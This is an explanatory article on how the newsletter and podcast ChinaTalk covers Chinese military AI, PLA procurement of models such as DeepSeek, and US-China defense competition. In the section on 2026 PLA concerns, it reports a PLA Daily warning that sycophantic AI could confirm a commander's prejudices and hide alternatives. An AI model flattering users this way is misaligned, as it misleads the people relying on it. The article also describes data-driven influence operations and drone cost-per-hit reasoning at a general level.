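# ChinaTalk on Chinese military AI and US-China competition in defense technology

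## What is ChinaTalk, and how does it cover military AI?

ChinaTalk is an American newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US policy. Its founder and editor-in-chief, Jordan Schneider, studied history at Yale and economics at Peking University, and has worked for the research firm Rhodium Group and the hedge fund Bridgewater. ChinaTalk now calls itself "a hybrid think tank and media outlet". Most of its output covers Chinese AI companies, semiconductors and trade. Since 2025, a growing share has covered how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), might use AI in war, and whether the Pentagon can adopt the technology as fast as American companies build it.

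In ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review*, published in January 2026, Schneider reported that the newsletter had 65,000 subscribers, 60 percent more than a year earlier. He also reported a million podcast downloads in 2025 and between 10,000 and 15,000 listens for a typical show. These are large numbers for foreign policy, and by his count only one think tank podcast in the field does better. ChinaTalk's influence is harder to judge. The claim that its readers "quite literally write the policies" on China is weak evidence because it comes from a pitch to advertisers.

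ChinaTalk has a small staff. Lily Ottinger, the managing editor, studied Mandarin in Taiwan and researches Sino-Russian relations. Irene Zhang writes about AI in China, Aqib Zakaria about semiconductors, robotics and industrial policy, and Quinn Ennis about supply chains and energy. None of their biographies mentions military service or a specialty in the PLA, so ChinaTalk relies heavily on outsiders for military questions.

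ChinaTalk has received grants from Coefficient Giving, Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, the Andrew Marshall Foundation, the think tank CSIS, the US-Japan Foundation and the AI company Anthropic. Its corporate sponsors have included Accenture Federal Services, which sells technology services to the US government. Schneider says that ChinaTalk accepts only unrestricted funding, which does not oblige it to produce a particular report, and that this has limited hiring. But it offers advertisers sponsored content and paid interviews. The Anthropic grant is especially relevant because the company's dispute with the Pentagon became a major subject of ChinaTalk's coverage in 2026.

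### The terms of the subject

The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party rather than to the Chinese state, and Xi Jinping commands it as chairman of the party's Central Military Commission. Its theorists describe modernization in three stages. Mechanization gave the force tanks, aircraft and warships. Informatization connected them through sensors, data networks and precision weapons. Intelligentization adds AI to sensing, command and weapons. The PLA calls the kind of war it expects to result "intelligentized warfare."

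The PLA is still working on all of the stages at once. In his October 2022 report to the party's Twentieth National Congress, Xi called for their integrated development and for faster work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The party leader's endorsement can steer budgets and research for years, but it doesn't show what any unit can do today.

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of turning commercial technology and talent to military use. *Overtaking on the Curve*, John Lee's 2023 study of Chinese defense AI, described China as drawing on its civilian economy to speed up military AI, and left open whether this would still work as the United States cut economic ties. A ChinaTalk guest pointed out that a mass of facial recognition data does not necessarily help anyone build a missile guidance system. On this account, talent transfers more easily, because a thriving commercial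 AI industry leads universities to train more graduates in the relevant skills, and the PLA can draw on that workforce even where no company sells it anything.

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, explained the definition in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* in March 2026. The definition covers more than most people imagine, including the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. The Phalanx runs on old-fashioned rule-based software and can track and shoot down incoming missiles by itself when there are too many for the crew to handle. Around 40 militaries have fielded similar systems since the early 1980s.

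Horowitz puts fire-and-forget missiles in a related category, semi-autonomous weapons. A pilot who believes an enemy radar is in a certain area launches the missile, which later switches on a seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody controls the missile after launch. A newer kind of weapon flies to an area and compares its camera images with those it was trained on until it finds a target such as a Russian tank.

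A weapon can be autonomous without using modern AI. Militaries can also use AI to sort intelligence or recommend plans to commanders, which can shape a war even if AI controls no weapons. Horowitz calls this use decision support and finds it more worrying than autonomous weapons. In much of the public argument about "killer robots," people treat the two as the same thing.

### Translations, interviews and a breakfast show

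ChinaTalk covers military matters in three forms, and they differ a good deal in the kind of evidence they offer.

One of ChinaTalk's methods is to translate and analyze Chinese sources. The model for this work is an annotated translation, published in November 2024, of a long interview with the chief executive of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. It appeared two months before DeepSeek became famous in the West. The staff have since applied the approach to security questions. ChinaTalk's *Sitemap* (2026) lists a piece on Chinese reactions to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and in October 2026 ChinaTalk ran two articles by Paddy Stephens on China's answer to Starlink, the American satellite internet network. Readers who know Chinese can check this kind of work, but others must trust the editors' choice of what to translate.

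Most of ChinaTalk's discussion of AI and war takes place in long interviews. Schneider talks to a specialist for an hour or more, and the newsletter often carries an edited transcript. Guests speak from experience, mostly without citing sources. In March 2025, for example, Shashank Joshi, defense editor of *The Economist*, gave figures for the accuracy of drones in Ukraine with and without AI guidance, based on conversations with drone pilots and what he had seen of the companies building the systems. This is good reporting but not a controlled test, and the same caution applies to many other numbers in the transcripts.

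Then there is Second Breakfast, a discussion show about American defense and the future of war. ChinaTalk released the first episode on August 10, 2025. The name is a Tolkien joke. Palantir, the defense software company, already had something called First Breakfast, and in ChinaTalk's *Launching our Defense Podcast!* Schneider marveled that it had left the sequel free. The original panel, as introduced by Schneider, in *Second Breakfast*, consisted of:

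- Tony Stark (presumably a pen name), an Army veteran and former congressional staffer who writes the newsletter *Breaking Beijing*.
- Justin McIntosh, a former Green Beret who also writes a newsletter and, according to later show notes from ChinaTalk, now works in defense technology.
- Eric Robinson, a lawyer and Army veteran who spent time at the National Counterterrorism Center and at the military's Joint Special Operations Command.

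The show is looser than the interviews, and ruder. The second episode went from drone attacks on American factories to why generals still print their email. Much of the evidence is personal recollection, as when McIntosh described Intel executives promising that they could replace a large part of Taiwan's chip production within months. (Stark's own estimate was ten years and half a trillion dollars.)

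The panel also disputes claims made by ChinaTalk's other guests, which is useful because Schneider's interviews seldom include a second specialist who might object. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, had told Schneider that there had been a drone war in Ukraine but no large-scale air war. Stark mostly agreed with Ryan's analysis, but McIntosh objected that destroying strategic bombers on a runway was air war. McIntosh also thought Ryan was too attached to the idea that military change comes in small, visible steps, since some leaps have taken everyone by surprise.

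AI is a minor topic on Second Breakfast. ChinaTalk's *Sitemap* (2025) lists about sixteen episodes of the show between August and December of that year, and two of the titles refer to AI or "warbots". Judging by their titles, the rest cover drones, procurement law, Venezuela, the Arctic and a fair amount of military history.

### From occasional interviews to a wartime show

Early in its coverage of military AI, ChinaTalk interviewed Paul Scharre twice. Scharre is a former Army Ranger who worked on policy in the office of the secretary of defense and later became director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The first interview covered how war changes as militaries adopt AI, and why using it is harder than people think. The second, based on Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, discussed the American lead over China in talent and computing power.

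ChinaTalk's coverage of the PLA developed separately, and for some time it had little to do with AI. Between September 2023 and October 2025, ChinaTalk filed eight posts under the heading "PLA". Half of the headlines mention purges of Chinese commanders, others concern a new rifle, an invasion fleet and nuclear deterrence, and none are about the PLA's use of AI.

The two lines of coverage began to meet in March 2025 with ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a conversation with Horowitz and Joshi. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) At the start of the transcript, Schneider complained that people debating AI and security either invoke "superweapons" by lazy analogy with the nuclear age or repeat the same arguments about hacking. He wanted to interview engineers and technologists about the bottlenecks in each field: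 autonomy, decision support, stealth, electronic warfare, robotics and missile defense. His model for the series was *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had tried something similar for biology. The series still needed a sponsor, so Schneider invited AI firms, defense technology companies, venture capital investors, universities and think tanks to get in touch.

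The series did follow. In his review of 2025, Schneider refers to "our AI and the Future of War series", though he doesn't list the episodes. The Hudson Institute's Center for Defense Concepts and Technology seems to have answered the call. It sponsored the interview with Ryan, which appeared in August 2025 as ChinaTalk's *War*, and Hudson also paid for ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on Cyber and AI*. Neither carries the name of the series, but both fit its subject. They fit the plan for guests less well, since Ryan is a retired general and Danzig a former secretary of the Navy. Schneider recorded the Danzig interview in July 2025, but ChinaTalk didn't release it until January 17, 2026, after six more months of progress in AI.

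Bryan Clark, who directs the Hudson center that paid for the Ryan episode, appeared on ChinaTalk in the autumn of 2025 and later became a regular on its defense show. ChinaTalk thanked the sponsor openly, and nothing suggests that Hudson shaped what Ryan said, but the same few institutions supply both the money and the experts.

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute over the military use of Anthropic's models at almost the same time as an American war with Iran began. Schneider covered both in one emergency episode. Horowitz's introduction to autonomous weapons followed within weeks, as did a ChinaTalk discussion with Horowitz, Clark and two others about the first American use against Iran of a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design.

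Schneider (2026) launched a new title, *WarTalk*, on March 16 with a two-hour conversation about AI and nuclear weapons. Second Breakfast adopted the name in April with an episode on who had won the Iran war. The same month, ChinaTalk ran a show on Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found decades-old flaws in widely used software, and on what such a model means for national power.

WarTalk was still running in November 2026, with Clark, McIntosh and Stark as regulars, but it had not become a show about AI. Schneider's notes for the edition after the midterm elections covered Iran, Congress, the possible impeachment of the defense secretary and a Cold War novel. AI appeared only as the tool Schneider had used to rebuild the novel's board game.

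### Who speaks

Former officials of the Biden administration supply much of the expertise on military AI. The main ones are:

- Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who was deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities. Horowitz has come on at least four times since March 2025, once with Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon colleague now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in ChinaTalk's *Second Breakfast* (2025).
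- Pranay Vaddi, now at Sandia National Laboratories and MIT, who handled arms control on the National Security Council.
- Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked for the National Security Commission on AI, the State Department and the National Security Council.
- Ben Buchanan, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies, who was a White House special adviser on AI.
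- Michael Sulmeyer, who was assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy.
- Ely Ratner, now at the Marathon Initiative, who was assistant secretary of defense for Indo-Pacific security affairs and who discussed the Iran ceasefire and competition with China in ChinaTalk's *WarTalk with Ely Ratner on Iran War Peace*.

These people know how the Pentagon and the White House make decisions and can describe what happened inside. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, McGuire recalls that defense officials were puzzled when he proposed in 2021 that the United States rule out AI for decisions to use nuclear weapons. But they are often explaining policies they helped write, or judging the administration that replaced theirs. That is a reason for caution when Horowitz finds the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons basically sound.

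ChinaTalk's regular sources outside government come from think tanks and the press. They include Scharre, Joshi, Ryan, Clark (a retired Navy submariner) and Emmy Probasco, a former Navy officer at the Georgetown center. Schneider once held a fellowship at Scharre's think tank, according to UNAM's *Jordan Schneider*, an older biography.

ChinaTalk's guests also include people from companies with something to sell. Christian Brose, the guest in ChinaTalk's *Serious or Not*, is president of the weapons maker Anduril and a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Alex Wang, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, ran Scale AI, a data company that worked with the Pentagon. Amodei was a guest in early 2025. A guest's job title doesn't always reveal such interests. For example, ChinaTalk discloses in the notes to the Mythos episode that Buchanan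 advises Anthropic.

None of these guests is a PLA officer, a Chinese official or a scholar at a Chinese institution. ChinaTalk's audience gets Chinese views on military questions through translation and summary, as in a January 2026 article that collected responses from Chinese scholars and social media users to American actions in Venezuela. This is hardly Schneider's fault, since few serving PLA officers would agree to appear on an American podcast. But when guests describe Beijing's intentions, nobody from the Chinese side is there to contradict them.

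## What has ChinaTalk reported about the Chinese military's use of AI?

Most of what ChinaTalk has published on the Chinese military's use of AI comes from an interview with a former Pentagon official, an article of translations from the Chinese military press, and remarks in episodes about other topics. Procurement records support much of it, but they are better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has.

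### Greg Allen on companies, diplomats and generals

ChinaTalk interviewed Greg Allen, a former Pentagon official who had moved to CSIS, in 2022 and published the transcript the following January in Schneider and Zhang's *China + AI = Military Advantage?* (2023). Allen doubted that facial recognition data would help anyone build a missile guidance system. He expected China's commercial success to help the PLA mainly by producing skilled people. He also thought China's AI industry was strong. In 2017 the Chinese government had set out to match the world's best AI research within about five years and to dominate the field by 2030. Allen said it had essentially reached the first goal, judging by China's share of the most cited papers.

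This account predates the spread of large language models. The systems Allen had in mind each did one job, and a model that recognizes faces is of little use for anything else. A general-purpose language model that writes code for a bank can also write code for an army or translate intercepted messages. The PLA can therefore now use the commercial product itself, as well as hire the graduates.

Allen's warning about Chinese diplomacy has held up better. In 2018, as he recalled, the foreign ministry said that China would support a ban on using AI-enabled autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Newspapers around the world reported that China favored a ban. But the foreign ministry belongs to the government and the PLA to the party, so Chinese diplomats do not always speak for the PLA, which had said little. Meanwhile, Chinese arms makers were advertising weapons that met the Pentagon's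 definition of autonomy, and had exported some. Allen's example was the Ziyan Blowfish A2. Unofficial meetings between scholars did not clarify China's position either, because a Chinese "academic" might be a serving general.

While Allen was at the Pentagon, American officials proposed talks on reducing the risks of military AI, and the Chinese "always refused." He wanted the talks because machine learning fails in strange ways, and a malfunction could look like an attack.

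That refusal no longer describes Chinese policy. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. After the two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this. China said, more vaguely, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Xi commands the PLA, so his word should count for more than the foreign ministry's did in 2018, but it is hard to say what he promised without a written text.

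### What the PLA press feared in 2023

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!* (Zhang, 2023) translated excerpts from PLA newspapers and social media. Few Chinese civilians read these publications, but the PLA uses them to train and educate its own people. Zhang found the writers preoccupied with "cognitive warfare," which means changing what an enemy's population and leaders believe in order to change what they do.

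Most of the excerpts are about what the United States might do to China. Mao Weihao, who teaches at the PLA's Army Command College, wrote that ChatGPT could analyze public feeling, produce false statements and help turn people against their government. Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan of the Academy of Military Sciences were more worried about ChatGPT itself. They saw the free version as bait and wrote that Chinese text made up only 0.1 percent of the training data, so ChatGPT's answers would carry American values to anyone who came to trust it.

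The columnist Wang Wenbo compared falling behind in generative AI to China's failure to mechanize before the Japanese invasion of 1937. Wang also claimed that Reuters had "released" thirty deepfake videos during the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, when Reuters had actually found the videos and reported on them. Irene Zhang points out that other Chinese outlets got this right and suspects that Wang changed the verb on purpose. A reader with only a machine translation would probably have missed the change.

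The proposals were partly defensive, calling for China to guard its data and build its own alternatives. Three researchers at the National University of Defense Technology described a more aggressive method, in which an algorithm would build a profile of each target from personal data, group similar people together, feed them tailored material, watch how they behaved and adjust. The researchers attributed parts of this to "foreign militaries" and never made clear whether they wanted the PLA to do it or expected it to be used against China.

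Wang Ligong and He Bing were more candid in the *PLA Daily*, the military's main newspaper. They recommended getting a story out first, appealing to the audience's own values, mixing truth with falsehood so that the enemy cannot check it, profiling opponents with data, and approaching the goal indirectly. Few of these methods require AI. The translated passage mentions ChatGPT only as a sign of how much the technology will change the world.

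### What it worried about in 2026

In 2023 the concern was that an American chatbot could mislead the Chinese public, but by 2026 there was a newer concern that AI could mislead the PLA's own officers. On June 9 the *PLA Daily* ran an article on AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Liu reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (2026) that the article warned a sycophantic model could confirm a commander's prejudices and hide the alternatives, making serious miscalculation more likely. The *PLA Daily* article also described the military as rapidly bringing generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming.

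*PLA Daily*'s official answer to such dangers is that a human commander decides. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles published since 2018 for this position. Articles that explicitly left the final decision to the commander when AI was involved rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. But articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so most of the increase reflects more writing about AI. The method counts keywords, and the newspaper prints only what the PLA authorizes. As Lim says, the results are evidence of the PLA's official position, not of what its officers think.

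*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers and reached similar conclusions. It found that the PLA wants AI throughout the process of finding and striking targets, but that many of its decision-makers are starting to see how difficult this will be and that connecting everything may give an enemy new weaknesses to exploit.

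### What China could learn from the Iran war

Four days into the American and Israeli attack on Iran, Schneider asked a panel on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* (2026) what China was learning from the war. Horowitz worried that China, which had watched American forces attack for two decades, could now also see American air defenses working at scale and look for weaknesses. Clark agreed that China would get useful data, but thought the United States was learning too. He said the defenses had worked against both ballistic missiles and drones, and crews had found cheaper ways than interceptors to stop Iran's Shahed drones, while the PLA had no comparable experience. Emmy Probasco agreed with Clark about the value of practice but still called the war "fantastic data for China."

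PLA authors have since written mostly about other things. Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer, summarizes their articles in Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026). Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei of the Academy of Military Sciences wrote about cheap Iranian drones using up costly interceptors, and about command posts that can keep working when others are lost. Their colleague Kuang Lasheng argued that American AI could speed up targeting only because people had spent years collecting intelligence, and that stale data would make even a powerful algorithm useless. Two authors at China's National Defense University also counted ports, power stations and data centers as important targets.

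None of this shows whether Horowitz was right. If the PLA has found a gap in American radar coverage, it is unlikely to reveal it in a newspaper. Graham also cautions that the articles do not prove any change in doctrine or purchasing. In them, researchers find support for ideas they already held, which is a reason to discount their confidence a little.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

At the end of the March panel, Probasco complained that nobody had talked about China. She and two colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had just studied the PLA's experiments with AI, and she called the range "pretty comprehensive."

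Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) draws on more than 9,000 unclassified requests for proposals, in which the PLA invited companies to bid for AI-related work in 2023 and 2024. The team used keywords and a language model to find and translate the relevant documents, then read a large subset themselves and checked translations against the Chinese.

PLA units asked for software to predict social unrest from news and social media, recognize submarines by sound, track satellites, and control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. They also wanted tools for the kind of cognitive warfare that columnists covered by Irene Zhang had discussed. One request was for a deepfake system that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and swap the faces of people in videos. Another was for a language model that would gather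 information from across the internet and analyze the targets of influence operations.

"Comprehensive" is a fair word for the range of these requests, but it doesn't describe their depth. The PLA gave most of them small budgets and often wanted results within three to six months, which suggests it was seeking prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons. They also counted generously, including some documents that never mention AI and space requests in which "algorithm" may just mean orbital mechanics. The documents have since disappeared from the web and CSET does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check the selection.

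An earlier CSET study shows who got the work. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. Some 3,789 organizations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The authors looked closely at the 338 that won two or more:

- State-owned companies won the most money, $242.9 million, at an average of about $747,000 per contract. The electronics giant CETC led them with 90 contracts.
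- Companies that report no state ownership won the most contracts, 764, but these averaged only about $170,000. There were 243 such companies. The most successful was iFlytek Digital, a speech and translation specialist with close ties to the better-known iFlytek, which won 20.
- Universities and research institutes won 423 contracts, averaging about $161,000. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and seven universities with close military ties took almost half.

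The signed contracts are decent evidence that military-civil fusion, which Allen had described as a policy, is being put into practice. Newer companies are winning contracts, though the old defense industry still gets the big ones. The 2,090 notices that state a value total only $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. Either the PLA was spending very little on AI or, more likely, most of the spending is secret or part of larger programs.

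### DeepSeek and Qwen

The CSET requests stop at the end of 2024, just before DeepSeek became famous. In later notices, PLA units ask for its models by name. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of these notices in about six months on a PLA procurement site, a small number given that the site posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies had won most of the contracts.

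McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, gave examples in April 2026:

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and other models, with functions including "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration."
- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US export controls cover, to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for research on radar-type and infrared signatures.
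- In August 2025 a unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and comparing images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

PLA researchers disagree about how good DeepSeek's models are. Cheung and Lau cite papers from the National University of Defense Technology that praise DeepSeek for running on modest Chinese chips. Researchers at an artillery and air defense academy objected that DeepSeek's R1 is too large for small drones, and that the "more compact" V3 reasons less well and sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. This comparison is puzzling and raises doubts about the testing, because DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3 and the full models are the same size.

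The newest evidence is a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published in November 2026. It is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models, but an annex covers the PLA's Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, an AI developer in Beijing. The Republican chairmen drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a rewritten agency story, gives some of the report's details. The PLA had sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, and had explored using these and other Chinese models on isolated networks to write software and run AI agents. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's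 headquarters several times, most recently in August, for undisclosed reasons.

The visits are new information, but the cyber drills may not be, because the story quotes the same two phrases, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration," that McFaul and Bresnick found in the Anhui notice. If both accounts rely on the notice, they count as one piece of evidence.

### From a tender to a working system

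That story's headline says that China's military "uses" AI for cyber drills. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models, although they concede that their documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption. In both cases, the published evidence is mostly requests.

A request shows that some unit wanted a product and had permission to ask for it. A company still has to bid, win and deliver something that works. The unit then has to connect it to real data, train people and trust it enough to use it in an exercise, let alone a war. A project can fail at any of these stages without leaving a public trace. An award notice shows that the PLA chose a supplier, but not that the product worked. A patent shows even less about the PLA. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation holds patents on drone clustering and air combat algorithms, and it could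 have obtained them without any military unit ever flying the drones.

These records can also understate the PLA's use of AI. The PLA does not advertise its most sensitive projects, so it may have fielded systems that appear in none of the records. Downloadable models make such omissions more likely, because a unit with suitable computers can install DeepSeek without buying anything.

### The purges

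Xi keeps removing commanders, which ought to matter if adoption depends on commanders who understand and trust the software. ChinaTalk's main guest on this subject is Jon Czin, a former CIA analyst who was China director on Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Brookings Institution.

In ChinaTalk's *PLA Purges*, from October 2025, Czin argued that the purges showed Xi's strength. He said Xi had gone after the military from the start of his rule because its corruption appalled him and because controlling the generals meant controlling the party. According to Czin, Xi puts officers' loyalty first but still cares about competence, and he values the few who fought Vietnam. Czin placed General Zhang Youxia, one of those veterans, in the inner circle that Xi would protect.

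Three months later, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, who ran the Joint Staff Department, were purged, leaving only Xi and the military's chief disciplinarian on the Central Military Commission. In ChinaTalk's *Xi's Military Meltdown*, Czin admitted that the case contradicted his model and that outsiders did not know why it had happened. He thought morale must be terrible, but he called the PLA's modernization "really impressive" and noted that it had staged a large exercise around Taiwan in December 2025, weeks after the previous round of purges. Czin said policy had so far stayed steady despite the turmoil over personnel, and he was watching for the point at which the turmoil would affect policy.

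Czin does not connect any of this in that interview to AI, which comes up only when Schneider jokes that lonely generals may be "chatting with DeepSeek."

Others do connect the two, but see the purges as a reason for the PLA to want AI rather than an obstacle to getting it. Lim argues that both the purges and the interest in AI come from Xi's distrust of his officers, and that he hopes machines will make up for the people he removes. Probasco and colleagues similarly think decision-support systems appeal to the PLA partly because its leaders doubt the officer corps' judgment. This is plausible, but the United States, Israel and Ukraine have also built such systems without purging their high commands, so distrust can't be the whole explanation.

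Replacing experienced officers with software also conflicts with the *PLA Daily*'s advice. Someone has to notice when a model's answers are skewed to please the commander, and an officer who has just seen his superiors purged may not want to object. It is unknown whether the purges have slowed the adoption of AI. CSET's large collections of requests and contracts end in December 2024, thirteen months before Zhang Youxia's fall.

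## How do ChinaTalk's guests expect AI to change war?

The PLA's requests show what Chinese officers want AI to do, but not how much it would change a war. ChinaTalk's fullest discussion of that question is Schneider's conversation with Michael Horowitz and Shashank Joshi, recorded on February 26, 2025, for its *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Both guests thought AI would change war a great deal but doubted that it would do so all at once.

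### The decisive moment

Schneider began with two earlier guests, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Alex Wang of Scale AI. He said they see AGI as a "Manhattan Project-type moment" after which war will never be the same. This is a fair summary of their views, but it omits some qualifications. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei avoids the term AGI and imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter," meaning millions of copies of a model that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields. He wants democracies to get there first and use their lead, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority. But he also devotes much of the essay to what would slow these models down, such as experiments that can't be sped up.

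Wang told members of Congress that AI "could completely change global politics and the nature of war," according to The Cipher Brief's *Data Is Ammo in AI Warfare*. In his ChinaTalk interview, he discussed three factors that limit a rapid takeoff to AGI.

Horowitz objected that this picture assumes AGI would arrive all at once and suddenly let a military solve problems it couldn't solve before. He allowed that this might happen, but said capabilities might also keep growing while people argue about whether they amount to AGI, partly because people tend to call whatever a computer has mastered mere programming. In that case, there would never be a day when one country had AGI and the other did not.

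He also objected that a technical breakthrough is not the same as government adoption. He worried most that American companies would lead the world while budget rules and Congress held the Pentagon back, and that China would get the breakthroughs later but use them sooner. Ben Buchanan made a similar argument in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, using the tank as an example of a weapon that a country can invent and then fail to use well.

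The point about adoption is the stronger one. AI has improved very quickly since the interview, through a series of models with no agreed moment of arrival, much as Horowitz described. This progress may look gradual to engineers, but it could look like a leap to a military that, by Horowitz's account, needs at least two years to get funding for a technology it wants.

Schneider asked what test result would convince Horowitz that AI was the next stealth bomber. Horowitz said this was the wrong way to think about AI, because it is a general-purpose technology like electricity. It can improve weapons directly, and it can also make a country richer and better able to pay for them. He didn't know whether a better model would bring a proportionate gain in military power. If AGI were like having 10,000 tireless Einsteins, he expected breakthroughs, perhaps in materials that hide aircraft from radar,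 batteries for laser weapons or sensors that find submarines, but he thought nobody could predict which would come or when.

In ChinaTalk's transcript, Joshi divides military AI into three categories based on what armies do with it: insight (finding Russian tanks in satellite images), autonomy (a machine that navigates or attacks with little supervision) and decision support. He thinks decision support could transform war the most, because it combines phone records, radio signals and radar images into one picture and helps a commander act on it faster than the enemy can. Decision support is also the hardest of the three to measure.

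### The price of a hit in Ukraine

Many of the drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones. The pilot wears goggles, sees through the drone's camera and steers it into the target, unless jamming cuts the signal first. With AI terminal guidance, the drone recognizes the target and steers itself over the last stretch, so a jammer near the target can't stop it by cutting the pilot's signal. Joshi put that stretch at 100 to 300 meters in most systems and up to two kilometers in some.

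Drone operators told Joshi that elite pilots hit 70 to 75 percent of the time and average pilots perhaps 15 to 20 percent. He put the rate for AI-guided drones at more than 80 percent. If each drone independently has the same chance *p* of hitting, an operator needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. The table assumes an illustrative price of $500 per drone.

| Operator | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
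|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot | 15–20% | 5.0–6.7 | $2,500–$3,333 |
| Elite pilot | 70–75% | 1.3–1.4 | $667–$714 |
| AI terminal guidance | 80% | 1.25 | $625 |

A commander who wants a 90 percent chance of at least one hit needs 11 to 15 drones with average pilots, or two with AI guidance.

The table overstates AI's cost advantage because it prices all the drones the same, though guidance costs extra. An army with average pilots could still pay $2,000 to $2,667 for a guided drone and break even on cost per hit. With an elite pilot, the break-even price is only $533 to $571, so guidance is barely worth the extra money. Guidance is mainly useful for getting elite results from people who, according to Joshi, need about half an hour of training.

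The calculation leaves out the cost of crews and reconnaissance, and a hit may not destroy the target. It is also unclear whether the 80 percent counts every drone launched or only those that reached the final approach. If it counts only those that reached the final approach, and half never got that far, the real rate would be 40 percent and the cost per hit would double to $1,250. Misses also aren't independent, since a decoy that fools one drone will probably fool every other drone with the same software.

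ChinaTalk's show notes for its 2026 episodes on Ukraine contain no newer hit rates, so Joshi's 80 percent is best read as an estimate from early 2025. Russian countermeasures may have lowered the rate since then, or better software may have raised it. Judging by the notes, the fight over signals also seems to have changed. In an episode with the analyst Rob Lee, Schneider refers to Russia's "increasingly serious attempt" to jam Starlink. According to the notes to an October 2026 episode with Michael Kofman, another analyst of the war, buying drones is useless without platoons and companies to fight with them, which is closer to Horowitz's point.

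### Precise mass, and where the swarms went

Horowitz sees these drones as one case of what he calls precise mass: large numbers of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons. For about forty years, he said, militaries paid more and more for each precise weapon. Now better software, better manufacturing and the spread of basic guidance technology are pushing the price down. He mentioned an American request for a cruise missile costing $150,000 to $300,000. At that price the Air Force could buy ten to twenty for the $3 million or so that he gave as the cost of an advanced one. (Horowitz helped to start Replicator, the Pentagon's program to field cheap autonomous systems quickly, so he has a stake in the idea.)

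The cheap missile would be easier to shoot down. That matters less if an army fires many at once, because the defender uses up interceptors on them and the expensive missiles behind them are more likely to get through. Military planners call this combination of cheap and expensive weapons a high-low mix. Joshi asked how anyone could know the right proportions, and Horowitz said only that they would differ by country and by war. An army can rely on a few superb weapons if it expects to win quickly, but it will run out of them in a long war.

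Joshi and Horowitz both saw limits to cheap autonomous weapons. In parts of eastern Ukraine, almost anything that moves is a military target, and a ship-hunting weapon in the Taiwan Strait would find targets similarly simple to identify. Joshi was much less confident about using such weapons in cities such as Tallinn or Taipei. Horowitz agreed, and called urban warfare the last place to expect autonomous weapons.

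Joshi's readers keep asking him what happened to drone swarms. Horowitz suggested that armies may not want them. A true swarm coordinates by radio, which an enemy can jam or hack, and autonomy was supposed to solve that problem. One person might instead oversee fifty weapons that each fly the last two kilometers alone and never communicate. The case for weapons that don't communicate is even stronger under water, where radio barely penetrates and acoustic links are clumsy.

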